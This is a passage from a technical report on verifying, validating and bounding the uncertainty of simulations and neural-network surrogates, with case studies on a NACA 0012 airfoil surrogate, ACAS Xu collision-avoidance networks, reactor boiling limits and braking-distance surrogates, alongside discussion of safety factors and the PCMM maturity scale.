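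For a finite-element code, theory predicts how fast the error should fall as the mesh gets finer. Jakeman and colleagues point out that neural networks generally have no known convergence rate outside particular classes of problem. Engineers can refine a mesh by halving its spacing, but they have no standard rule for how much wider or deeper to make a network when the training data double. If doubling the data reduces the error from 4% to 3%, they can't tell whether that is normal or a sign of a mistake in the code.

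Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. A network may also settle on weights that are better only than similar weights, which adds an optimisation error. A polynomial fitted by least squares largely avoids this error because a computer can find its single best solution almost exactly. *A Discrete Neural Operator with Adaptive Sampling for Surrogate Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other sources of error, the network's limited capacity and the limited training data. Comparing the network with a simulation measures the combined effect of all three, and only at the conditions simulated.

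A learned surrogate may even lack an input it needs. Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors*, explain that a quantity can be "silent" in the training data because it hardly varied there. The developer then sees no reason to include it. In the airfoil study by Kirsch and colleagues, for example, every simulation used a Mach number of 0.15, and the network takes only the angle of attack and the Reynolds number. At Mach 0.6 and a small angle, compressibility would increase the lift by roughly a quarter, but the network would return the same answer as at Mach 0.15. With a physics-based model, the equations usually show which inputs matter.

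### Held-out tests and what they leave out

The usual evidence is a held-out test, in which developers keep back some simulation runs and compare the surrogate with them after training. Suppose they draw $n$ test conditions at random from the same population as future uses, and every error is within the tolerance. They can then say with 95% confidence that the share of future conditions outside the tolerance is at most

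$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 25 test runs, as in the crash study, the limit on the failure rate is 11%. With 300 runs it is 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs. The result doesn't limit how large the errors are in the failing cases. It also doesn't hold if the developers used the same runs to choose between networks, or if users run the surrogate under a different mix of conditions.

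Jakeman and colleagues consider a held-out test insufficient for solution verification because it doesn't show how the error would change with more data or a larger network. Many of their 16 recommendations, such as stating the model's purpose, apply to any simulation. The table shows those that most change verification and validation.

| Step | Physics-based simulation | Learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
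| Code verification | Compare the observed order of accuracy with theory | Train on data from a known, randomly generated model and check that training recovers it; vary the training sample and the random start |
| Solution verification | Refine the mesh and extrapolate | Repeat those variations on a realistic benchmark, with the network size and amount of data meant for use |
| Validation | Compare with independent measurements | Do the same, and check that the training data represent the application |
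| Prediction uncertainty | Include numerical, input, parameter and model error | Also include errors from finite training data and imperfect optimisation |

The test with a randomly generated model is the nearest equivalent of a manufactured solution, since the developer knows the right answer in advance. It is a weaker test because success shows only that the training code can recover functions the network represents easily, which may be much smoother than a real flow. Jakeman and colleagues also recommend plotting the error against the amount of data when no theory predicts how fast the error should fall, because a steady fall is still some evidence that the method works.

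Other recommendations cover choices that developers often don't report. If some simulations crash and the developer deletes them, the training set has a gap where the physics may be hardest. The loss function, which measures the errors that training tries to reduce, should suit the surrogate's purpose. Mean squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, while an asymmetric loss can deliberately shift the surrogate's predictions towards the safe side. Developers should also compare a network with simpler surrogates and good conventional solvers. In a review that Jakeman and colleagues cite, McGreivy and Hakim found that 79% of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations claimed to outperform a weak baseline.

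None of this yields an error bound. Jakeman and colleagues write that significant research is still needed before anyone can reliably estimate model error in purely learned models outside the tested conditions.

### Uncertainty from the surrogate itself

Some surrogates return an uncertainty with each prediction. A Gaussian process does so by treating the simulation's output as a random function whose values at nearby inputs are correlated. A common choice for the correlation at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the distance over which the output stays similar. If the simulation runs contain no random noise and the average output is known, the standard deviation at a new condition $x$ is

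$$s(x) = \sigma\sqrt{1 - \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T} K^{-1} \mathbf{k}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the overall standard deviation of the output, $K$ contains the correlations between the existing runs, and $\mathbf{k}$ contains their correlations with the new condition. The uncertainty is zero at a simulated condition and grows with distance from it.

Suppose an engineer has simulated a temperature at 10 and 12 MPa and needs to predict it at 11 MPa, with $\sigma$ equal to 10 degrees. If $\ell$ is 2 MPa, the prediction's standard deviation is 1.7 degrees. If $\ell$ is 1 MPa, it is 5.9 degrees. The simulated temperatures affect the standard deviation only through $\sigma$ and $\ell$, which developers usually choose to fit them.

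If the assumptions are right, the true output lies within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time. But a single $\ell$ implies that the output is equally smooth everywhere. If the output changes gently over most of the range and jumps where the flow turns turbulent, the fitted $\ell$ may be a compromise, and the stated uncertainty near the jump will be far too small. Jakeman and colleagues also warn that the predicted variance covers only part of the total uncertainty. Gaussian processes work best for a single output with few inputs and limited data. Doubling the number of runs makes the standard calculation take about eight times as long, so large datasets need approximations.

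Developers of neural networks often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starts, sometimes on different samples of the data, and treat the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. For predictions $q_j$ with average $\bar q$ and a simulated value $q$,

$$\text{average of } (q_j - q)^2 = (\bar q - q)^2 + \text{variance of the } q_j.$$

The spread measures only the last term. If five networks predict 180, 181, 181, 181 and 182 MPa and the simulation gives 190, the variance is 0.4 but the mean squared error is 81.4. All five networks learned from the same simulations, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

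Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two networks' predictions differ by 20 MPa, at least one is wrong by 10 MPa or more, but if they agree, both could be wrong by any amount.

### A neural surrogate for an airfoil

In their NACA 0012 study, Kirsch and colleagues at Sandia and Texas A&M University used several of these methods on a case with good wind-tunnel data. They simulated flow at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million, at angles of attack from −10° to 10°. They left out steeper angles partly because some simulations there did not converge. The network had layers of 28, 128 and 256 nodes, and in each run they trained it on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

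The main accuracy figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, repeated three times. The table compares the resulting errors with two other uncertainties in the study.

| Quantity | Lift coefficient | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Network's typical error relative to the simulation | 0.00057 | 0.00022 |
| Numerical uncertainty of the simulation (GCI) | Generally below 0.01 | Generally below 0.001 |
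| Variation between repeated wind-tunnel readings | Up to 0.004 | Up to 0.0002 |

For lift, the network's error is much smaller than the variation between wind-tunnel readings, and it may also be smaller than the mesh error in the simulations. For drag, it is about as large as the experimental variation.

The 100 repeated runs gave three to seven test predictions at each angle, and the largest was nearly always within 10% of the average. Using the difference between the largest prediction and the average as the surrogate's uncertainty misses errors that the runs share, and it also ignores how far predictions fall below the average. If four runs predicted 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.44, the average would be 0.49 and the stated uncertainty 0.02, although the lowest prediction is 0.05 below the average.

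Kirsch and colleagues also predicted lift and drag at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations, and compared the results with measurements. The predictions were about as accurate as at the simulated Reynolds numbers. They suggest that the network should be similarly accurate for any condition between training points. That is plausible for this airfoil, where the coefficients change smoothly, but testing one intermediate Reynolds number isn't enough to show it in general. The uncertainty was greatest near −10° and 10°, where the flow is more complex and the network has training data on only one side.

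At most angles, the surrogate's predictions differed from the wind-tunnel data by more than the estimated uncertainty, so the surrogate has a real bias that a correction might remove. In their slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024) judge the error substantial but arguably manageable, and advise users to correct for it or design more conservatively. They also prepared a datasheet that records the origin and limitations of the training data, so that users depend less on the developer's memory.

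### Predicting the error and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can fit a second model to predict a surrogate's error instead of relying on the surrogate's own uncertainty. Its inputs are indicators that are easy to compute, such as the distance to the nearest training run or the spread of an ensemble. *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, an undated abstract by Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, describes a follow-up study of the same airfoil that includes such a regression. They widened the range of conditions, held back several points to test the predicted validation error, and compared the surrogate's performance near the edges of the range with that further inside. The abstract gives no results.

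An error model can underestimate a surrogate's error, but engineers can correct it with held-out runs. Suppose they have 99 runs that they used to build neither the surrogate nor the error model. For each run, they divide the surrogate's actual error by the predicted error, then sort the 99 ratios and take the 95th smallest. If that ratio is 1.8, they multiply every future error prediction by 1.8. For a new condition from the same population, the surrogate's error then has at least a 95% chance of falling within the corrected prediction. This method is called conformal prediction. It works even if the error model is poor, but the limits it gives will then be very wide.

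The 95% is an average over all conditions. If 4% of future uses fall in a difficult region, the limit could fail in every one of them and still hold in 96% of cases overall. The guarantee also stops applying if users move to conditions the held-out runs don't represent.

Distance-based detection addresses that problem by rejecting inputs that differ too much from the training data. For medical predictors, Aldieri and colleagues propose a "safety layer" that compares each new patient with those in the training and test data. If the patient seems to come from a different population, the system refuses to predict or warns the doctor. To catch silent quantities, the layer has to check more than the predictor's inputs. If a predictor uses 5 of 20 measurable quantities, the developers still need all 20 for every patient. For the airfoil, a layer that checked Mach number would reject a request at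 Mach 0.6.

These checks detect unfamiliar inputs but don't measure error. A familiar input may lie near a sharp change in the output that the surrogate has learned badly, and the checks can't flag an input that is unusual only in a quantity nobody recorded.

### Proving what a network can output

Formal verification can establish a fact about a network's output for every input in a box, including inputs that nobody has tested. Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which returns $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network that computes

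$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ must lie between −0.5 and 1. This is a valid bound, but the actual range is only 0 to 0.5, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. Splitting the box in half and checking each half separately narrows the bound to between 0 and 1.

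A more exact method treats each ReLU as either on or off, which makes the network linear in each case. Two ReLUs give at most four cases to check, but 300 could give $2^{300}$. Solvers rule out most cases early, but computing time can still grow exponentially with network size. Approximate methods are faster but sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

Proving the range of a surrogate's output doesn't bound its error. If engineers prove that a network's predicted drag coefficient stays between 0.008 and 0.010 throughout a box of inputs, they still need to know what the simulation would return there to bound the error. For most surrogates, the simulation's results are known only at scattered points. Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual in having a complete reference.

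### Replacing a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part takes the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in lookup tables, one for each previous advice. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations, and together they take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers.

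According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification tool for neural networks, researchers had replaced the 2 GB ACAS Xu table with 45 networks that needed less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that was not enough for the networks because a continuous function can give wrong outputs between any two tested points. The tool could prove specific properties of individual networks, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

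The networks were also least accurate where the advice mattered most, in situations that called for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables at every relevant stored point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table advised "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advised a turn. An average would hide this difference. If 95% of situations needed no turn, a network that was right in 98% of those and 60% of the rest would score 96% overall. Not every mismatch is dangerous, since a strong left turn in place of a weak one also counts as an error.

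Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping part of the table as a fallback, called a safety net. Their design works in four steps:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are points in the table.
2. For each box, they use formal verification to check that the network can give only advice that the table gives at one of the corners.
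3. They store the table entries for every box where they can't establish this.
4. In flight, the system checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If so, it uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

If the corners of a box are labeled "weak left" and "strong left", the network may return either anywhere inside the box, but not "clear of conflict". If a verification tool fails to prove a true property, the system stores a box unnecessarily, which takes memory but isn't unsafe.

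Damour and colleagues demonstrated this only for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation and flew at one fixed pair of speeds, which left 304,000 boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases and that the fallback needed at most 162 kB. The full tables contain 1,440 combinations of the three quantities that Damour and colleagues held fixed, so a complete fallback could be much larger.

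Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have since built open-source safety nets for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Of the many network designs they compared, those with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes gave the best balance. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and small tables corrected the rest. Together, the networks and correction tables were almost a thousand times smaller than the original tables for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. But the original tables for these simplified systems are up to 10,000 times smaller than the full specification, so these results don't yet show that a complete system would fit.

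The new guarantee also differs because Christensen and colleagues checked every point in the table individually, whereas Damour and colleagues checked continuous boxes. Checking the points is enough if the aircraft rounds its measurements to the nearest stored point before passing them to the network. Otherwise, the network's output between the points remains unchecked.

Boniol and colleagues avoid the approximation. They convert each table into a binary decision diagram, which stores repeated patterns of decisions only once and returns exactly the same advice as the table. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for a full table or about 94 MB for one that stores only the final advice. The diagrams leave out the scores of the rejected options, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. For a single intruder, however, the diagrams weaken the case for a neural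 network.

The diagrams also made it possible to check the tables themselves. The Reluplex work proposed ten properties and proved them for some of the networks, but four of the ten failed in at least one table. A proof about a surrogate therefore doesn't carry over to the model it replaces, and a safety net can reproduce the table perfectly and still break a rule that engineers expected the system to follow.

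Most engineering surrogates have no complete table to fall back on. In the crash study, the fallback would be another 15-minute simulation, which is acceptable during design but would be too slow to use in flight.

### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

Conventional aviation software standards call for tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which developers can't do with millions of trained weights. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that some learned systems, such as one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with existing processes up to level C. More critical systems need additional methods.

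An EASA concept paper adds training and model verification to the usual development process. EASA expects applicants to give measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, verify the model against written requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, including unusual combinations. The ACAS Xu tables suit these objectives well because they serve as a complete specification. A useful limit on the error in new conditions is much harder to establish for a network trained on 200 simulations. EASA has also published the final report of a consortium's research project on representative data, generalisation and robustness. The project's first findings contributed to the second issue of the concept paper, and the agency expects the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

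The main industry standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, is still being written. It will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies the committee's unfinished work to ACAS Xu, using structured arguments that link each safety claim to evidence.

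The publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In mid-2025, EUROCAE gave a target of 31 December 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on a draft until mid-September, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and a separate report on reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. ASME's VVUQ 70 was also not available as of March 2026.

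## Safety factors and margins for model uncertainty

Engineers have to build aircraft and run reactors using models they know are imperfect. They allow for the error by keeping a margin between the predicted value and the limit that must not be crossed. Some margins are fixed numbers based on decades of experience. Engineers calculate others from the model's measured errors.

### The fixed factor of 1.5

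For large aeroplanes, the best-known margin is the factor of safety in section 25.303 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under wording that dates from 1970, manufacturers must multiply limit loads, the highest loads expected in service, by 1.5 unless another rule sets a different value. The factor applies to the external loads, not to the calculated stress. If a structure bends enough to change how it carries its load, 1.5 times the load may produce more than 1.5 times the stress, so engineers have to analyse the structure at the higher load.

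Nobody derived the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 from a theory of model error. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, American designers of the early 1920s used a nominal factor of 2.0. The US Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail. When it made 1.5 a formal design requirement in 1934, aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely. Various spacecraft have used a factor of 1.4.

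Zipay and colleagues write that the safety factor should cover loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. On the Space Shuttle, analysts calculated a part's strength from its average thickness on the drawing or 1.1 times its minimum thickness, whichever was less, so a part made at the minimum could be about 9% thinner than the one they analysed.

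In rare cases, aircraft encounter loads above their design limit. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in a gust well above its limit. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, but its crew landed it with substantial damage and no deaths.

Zipay and colleagues also state clearly that the factor does not cover errors in structural analysis or modelling, poor design, manufacturing mistakes, or variation in material strength, which has its own statistical allowance. Others interpret the factor more broadly. *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a bulletin on US military design guidance, renames the 1.5 factor and describes it as compensating for various issues in design, manufacturing and upkeep. Muller and Schmid, in an older US Air Force report, also write that it covers many contingencies.

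The extra strength helps prevent failure whatever the cause, so the broader interpretation is right in that sense. But an engineer who counts on it in advance to cover modelling error leaves less of it for a severe gust.

### Extra factors for untested models

Space programmes use a separate factor to allow for model error. Engineers predict launch loads with a coupled loads analysis, which joins a model of the spacecraft to a model of the rocket. Early in a project, nobody has tested the spacecraft's structure, so its model may be very inaccurate. NASA practice is to multiply the early load predictions by a model uncertainty factor, which engineers may reduce to 1.0 as mechanical tests increase their confidence in the model.

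Suppose the first analysis predicts a load of 40 kilonewtons (kN) on a bracket, and the team applies a model uncertainty factor of 1.5 and designs for 60 kN. After a vibration test, the corrected model predicts 50 kN, and the team lowers the factor to 1.1, which gives 55 kN. The bracket is still strong enough, although the predicted load has risen by 25%. Without the factor, the team would have had to redesign it.

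NASA's *Load Analyses of Spacecraft and Payloads* (2026) includes new guidance that engineers should not use uncertainty factors in place of factors of safety. With a factor of safety of 1.4, the first bracket would therefore need to withstand 84 kN rather than 60 kN.

Once the uncertainty factor reaches 1.0, the calculation contains no explicit allowance for model error. That is reasonable if the tests exercised the behaviour that matters during launch. But a vibration test may barely excite a joint that carries a large load in flight, so the model could still be wrong about it.

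### The 95/95 limit for boiling models

With enough measurements, engineers can calculate a margin from the model's errors. In a pressurised-water reactor, they express it through the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which is the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux. At a ratio of 1, the model predicts a boiling transition. Because the predicted critical heat flux may be too high, the ratio has to stay above a limit greater than 1.

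This is the limit that protects the hottest rod with 95% probability at 95% confidence. Kaizer and colleagues explain how developers calculate it. For each test, they divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If these ratios follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\ell = m - k s, \qquad \text{DNBR limit} = \frac{1}{\ell} + b,$$

where $k$ is a tolerance factor from published tables and $b$ is any extra allowance, often just the result of rounding up.

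Suppose there are 100 ratios with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The tolerance factor is 1.927, so

$$\ell = 1.00 - 1.927 \times 0.08 = 0.846, \qquad \frac{1}{0.846} \approx 1.18.$$

The heat flux may therefore be at most about 85% of the predicted critical value.

If the developers knew the true mean and standard deviation, $k$ would be 1.645, because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. They have only a sample, which may look better than the full population, and the larger factor allows for this. With fewer tests the limit is stricter, even if the mean and the standard deviation are the same:

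| Number of tests | Tolerance factor | DNBR limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.911 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 2.396 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1.927 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.727 | 1.16 |

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed, and from the same population as the model's errors in the plant. It therefore holds only inside the domain the tests represent.

If the errors aren't normally distributed, developers can use Wilks' method, which uses the order of the ratios and doesn't assume a particular distribution. With 100 randomly sampled tests, they can take the second-smallest ratio as $\ell$. There is a 96% chance that at least two of the 100 ratios fall in the lowest 5% of the population, in which case at least 95% of the population lies above $\ell$.

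When developers cannot pool the data and must base the limit on the worst group, it can rise considerably. Suppose 25 of the 100 tests used a different distribution of heat along the rods, and their ratios have a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The tolerance factor for 25 tests is 2.292, and the limit rises to 1.29. Part of the increase comes from the lower mean and the rest from the smaller sample.

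NRC staff prefer to accept limits with no extra allowance beyond rounding. An allowance above 1% suggests that the calculation has missed some uncertainty. The size of the allowance is usually a matter of judgement, and there is often little reason to prefer it to a slightly larger or smaller value.

For boiling-water reactors, the criterion is instead that at least 99.9% of the rods must avoid the transition. The model's standard deviation is one input to a larger calculation that also depends on the core's design. Developers increase the standard deviation to compensate if the model overpredicts on average, but they generally get no credit if it underpredicts, which is the safe direction.

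### The ratio of margin to uncertainty

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories face a harder problem, because they cannot test a complete weapon. In the early 2000s they developed an approach called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), according to Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger, in *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*. Analysts compare a measure of performance with a requirement, taking account of all the relevant uncertainties. They often summarise the result as a ratio:

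$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{\text{distance from the best estimate to the limit}}{\text{uncertainty in that distance}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the margin is larger than the stated uncertainty. What this implies depends on how the analysts define $U$.

If a battery must supply at least 28 volts and a model predicts an average of 31 volts, the margin is 3 volts. Individual batteries vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 volts. The model's average may also be wrong by up to 2 volts in either direction, and this unknown error is the same for every battery.

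The same evidence can give different ratios, depending on how analysts account for model error and random variation. Some combine the two into one standard deviation. If they treat every model error between −2 and +2 volts as equally likely, the model error has a standard deviation of 1.15 volts, and the combined standard deviation is 1.26 volts. Taking $U$ as two combined standard deviations gives a ratio of 1.19. Others add the worst model error to two standard deviations of random variation, so $U$ is 3 volts and the ratio is exactly 1.

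The combined calculation gives a battery about a 0.1% chance of failing by falling below 28 volts. The separate calculation gives a failure rate between almost zero and 2.3%, depending on the model error.

Combining random variation and model error gives decision-makers a single probability to compare with other risks. *On a Best-Estimate Approach to the Calculation of Dryout Probability* (Adamsson and Le Corre, 2011) does this for reactor fuel, with one error term for both random effects and model deficiencies. However, the probability depends on an assumption for which there may be no evidence, such as that all model errors within 2 volts are equally likely. The p-boxes that Roy, Oberkampf and Patil used keep random variation and model error separate, but the resulting range of probabilities can be too wide to support a decision.

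Combining model error and variation between batteries into one figure can also make a backup look safer than it is. Someone who knew only the combined 0.1% failure probability might assume that two batteries fail independently and calculate a one-in-a-million chance of losing both. But the batteries share the same model error, so if it is large, both are likely to be weak. Under the same assumptions, the true chance of losing both is about 11 times higher. Testing more batteries of the same type against the model would reduce uncertainty about the shared error, whereas buying a second battery would not. For a safety decision, it is therefore better to report the two sources of uncertainty separately, even if someone combines them later.

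Schroeder and colleagues add that a ratio always depends on supporting information, such as how well the data represent the conditions of use. The shape of the distribution also matters. Assuming a bell curve often makes little difference to an estimated average, but it can greatly change the estimated chance of a rare failure. A goodness-of-fit test may not reveal the problem, since it can only show that the data are inconsistent with the curve.

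### Surrogates shifted to the safe side

Engineers can build the margin into a surrogate's predictions. For example, aircraft can carry systems that estimate braking distance and warn pilots when the runway ahead may be too short. The full physics model takes too much memory and computing time to run on board, so they use a surrogate. Overestimating the distance is safe, but underestimating it could let an aircraft run off the end of the runway.

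Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, define a surrogate $g$ as safe if it rarely falls below the reference model $f$:

$$P\big(g(X) \ge f(X)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is a random landing condition and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rate of underestimates. The method has three main steps:

1. Train a neural network on results from the reference model.
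2. Run both models on a separate calibration set and find the network's largest underestimate.
3. Add that amount to every future prediction.

After the shift, the calibration set contains no underestimates. But the researchers chose the shift to produce that result, so an ordinary confidence limit, which assumes a shift fixed in advance, does not apply. They instead prove a limit that holds for all possible shifts at once, including the one they chose.

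*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports results from an Airbus case with 544,000 training samples and 181,000 samples each for calibration and testing. Before its predictions were shifted upward, a network trained in the usual way underestimated the braking distance in 55% of the test cases. After the shift, the underestimation rate on the test set was at most 1 in 100,000. The guaranteed upper limit on this rate was higher, at 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the limit fails because the calibration set was unrepresentative.

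The shift made the predictions much less accurate. The ordinary network had a mean squared error of 5.3 before the shift. After shifting, the error was between 94 and 142, depending on the training method. The lowest figure came from a new method that penalises large shifts. Much of the loss in accuracy occurs because a single bad prediction in the calibration set can determine the shift for every landing.

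As with conformal prediction, the correction based on held-out errors described earlier, the guarantee holds only on average over all conditions, so the network could underestimate the distance every time in a rare combination of weight and runway surface. The guarantee also covers only the difference between the surrogate and the reference model, which may itself differ from a real aircraft.

In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) later replaced the probability with a proof that the network exceeds the reference model everywhere in a given domain. One way to guarantee this relies on the fact that braking distance rises with speed. Suppose the reference distance is 1,500 metres at 60 metres per second and 1,600 metres at 62. If a network's output never falls as speed rises, and it returns at least 1,600 metres at 60, it cannot underestimate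 the distance at any speed between the two.

This guarantee makes the network much less accurate. Ducoffe reports a root-mean-square error of 446 for a network trained this way, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network. Ducoffe also describes a method that doesn't require the network's output to rise with speed. It divides the domain into small regions and calculates provable upper and lower limits on the network's error in each. Engineers can use those limits to see where the network overestimates more than necessary.

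Other recent work tries to fit the margin to local conditions. Dubey (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, found that standard conformal prediction did not reliably give the right uncertainty in each part of the input range for neural surrogates of particle collisions, and proposed a version that learns local intervals. *Trustworthy direct interval propagation via conformal prediction in neural network surrogates (2026)* applies a conformal correction to surrogates that return a range instead of a single value. The corrected ranges contained the true results more reliably.

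### Where margins fail

Shifting a prediction to add a margin only helps if engineers know which direction is unsafe. Suppose a pump vibrates at 40 and 50 hertz, and its bracket's natural frequency must stay clear of both. If the model predicts 45 hertz, shifting the prediction up or down brings it closer to one of those frequencies. The engineer needs an interval instead, which could come from one surrogate that always overestimates and another that always underestimates. An explanation of a neural network may also have no safe direction in which to shift it.

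The margin also needs a meaningful scale. Adamsson and Le Corre point out that the critical power ratio, the usual measure for boiling-water reactors, cannot be measured directly while conditions are changing. The scale of such a measure has no physical meaning, so a value twice as far from the limit is not necessarily twice as safe. They propose using experiments to convert the calculated margin $M$ into a probability that the fuel dries out, even when the only observation is whether it did. One version of their formula is

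$$P(\text{dryout}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aM + b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the tests. If $a = -20$ and $b = 0$, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a 12% chance of dryout, and a margin of 0.3 to about 0.25%. For another model the same margins could correspond to very different probabilities.

Even a well-defined margin can run out if several people rely on it independently. Suppose a part can carry exactly 1.5 times its limit load according to the analysis, and its stress is proportional to the load divided by its thickness. The table shows how four separate allowances would use up that factor:

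| What someone expects the factor to cover | Remaining factor |
|---|---|
| Analysis assumed a part 1.1 times as thick as the real one | 1.36 |
| Model predicts stresses that are too low, and the real ones are 10% higher | 1.24 |
| A gust produces 20% more than the limit load | 1.03 |
| The material is 5% weaker than assumed | 0.98 |

The part breaks, even though none of these allowances came close to 50%. To prevent this, someone has to keep a single record of everything that uses up the margin. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) takes this approach for reactor accidents, requiring the combined uncertainty from the computer code and its application to be less than the design margin.

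No safety factor applied to a model's output protects against a type of failure that the model leaves out. For example, a steel strut one metre long and 10 millimetres square, pinned at both ends, buckles under a compressive load of about 1,650 newtons. A model that checks stress alone would give a safety factor of 15 at this load, because the stress is only 16 MPa and the steel yields at 250 MPa.

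The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires applicants to identify the physical processes that matter in an accident, rank them by importance, and model all the important ones. Applicants must also compare predictions with every important measured variable, because canceling errors may make a single variable match. An uncertainty analysis done afterwards can still miss a process that the applicant did not identify.

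## Scoring the maturity of a simulation's evidence

A margin calculated from a model's errors is only as reliable as the evidence about those errors. That evidence may fill hundreds of pages with mesh studies, test reports and uncertainty analyses, and the manager approving a design needs to know where the evidence is weak. Assessors can identify the weak areas by grading each kind of evidence on a short scale.

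Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a scale, the PCMM, for scoring the maturity of a simulation's evidence in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007). Assessors give each of the scale's six elements a level from 0 to 3.

### What separates the levels

The table condenses the main requirements.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
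|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and representation | Little or no detail | Major parts defined, much simplified | Major parts and some minor ones well defined | All parts "as built", including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Empirical or unknown formulas | Partly physics-based, calibrated on related systems | Physics-based for all important processes, with significant calibration | Physics-based throughout, with minimal calibration |
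| Code verification | Minimal testing | Regular software tests and a few benchmarks | Order of accuracy checked for some algorithms | Order of accuracy checked for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Numerical error judged qualitatively | Numerical error estimated to be small for some outputs | Numerical error small for all important outputs |
| Validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Comparisons of limited relevance, or with poorly known experimental uncertainty | Errors quantified for some key outputs | Errors quantified for all important outputs, under relevant conditions |
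| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Fixed inputs only | Random variation and lack of knowledge mixed together | The two kept separate, and most inputs studied | Comprehensive study with no significant assumptions |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Levels 2 and 3 also require peer review, and level 3 requires independent reviewers, such as the customer or people from another organisation. Teams often meet only some of a level's requirements, so assessors can give fractional scores. A team that meets half the requirements for level 2 might get 1.5.

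Oberkampf and colleagues wrote these criteria for simulations that solve differential equations. A data-fit surrogate would probably score 0 for physics because it is purely empirical, even if it matched every measurement.

Because numerical error can hide model error, the PCMM caps the scores for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. This cap is weak because the scale ends at 3, so it matters only if a verification score is below 1. A team that has never estimated its numerical error can still score 2 for validation.

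### Evidence, accuracy and target levels

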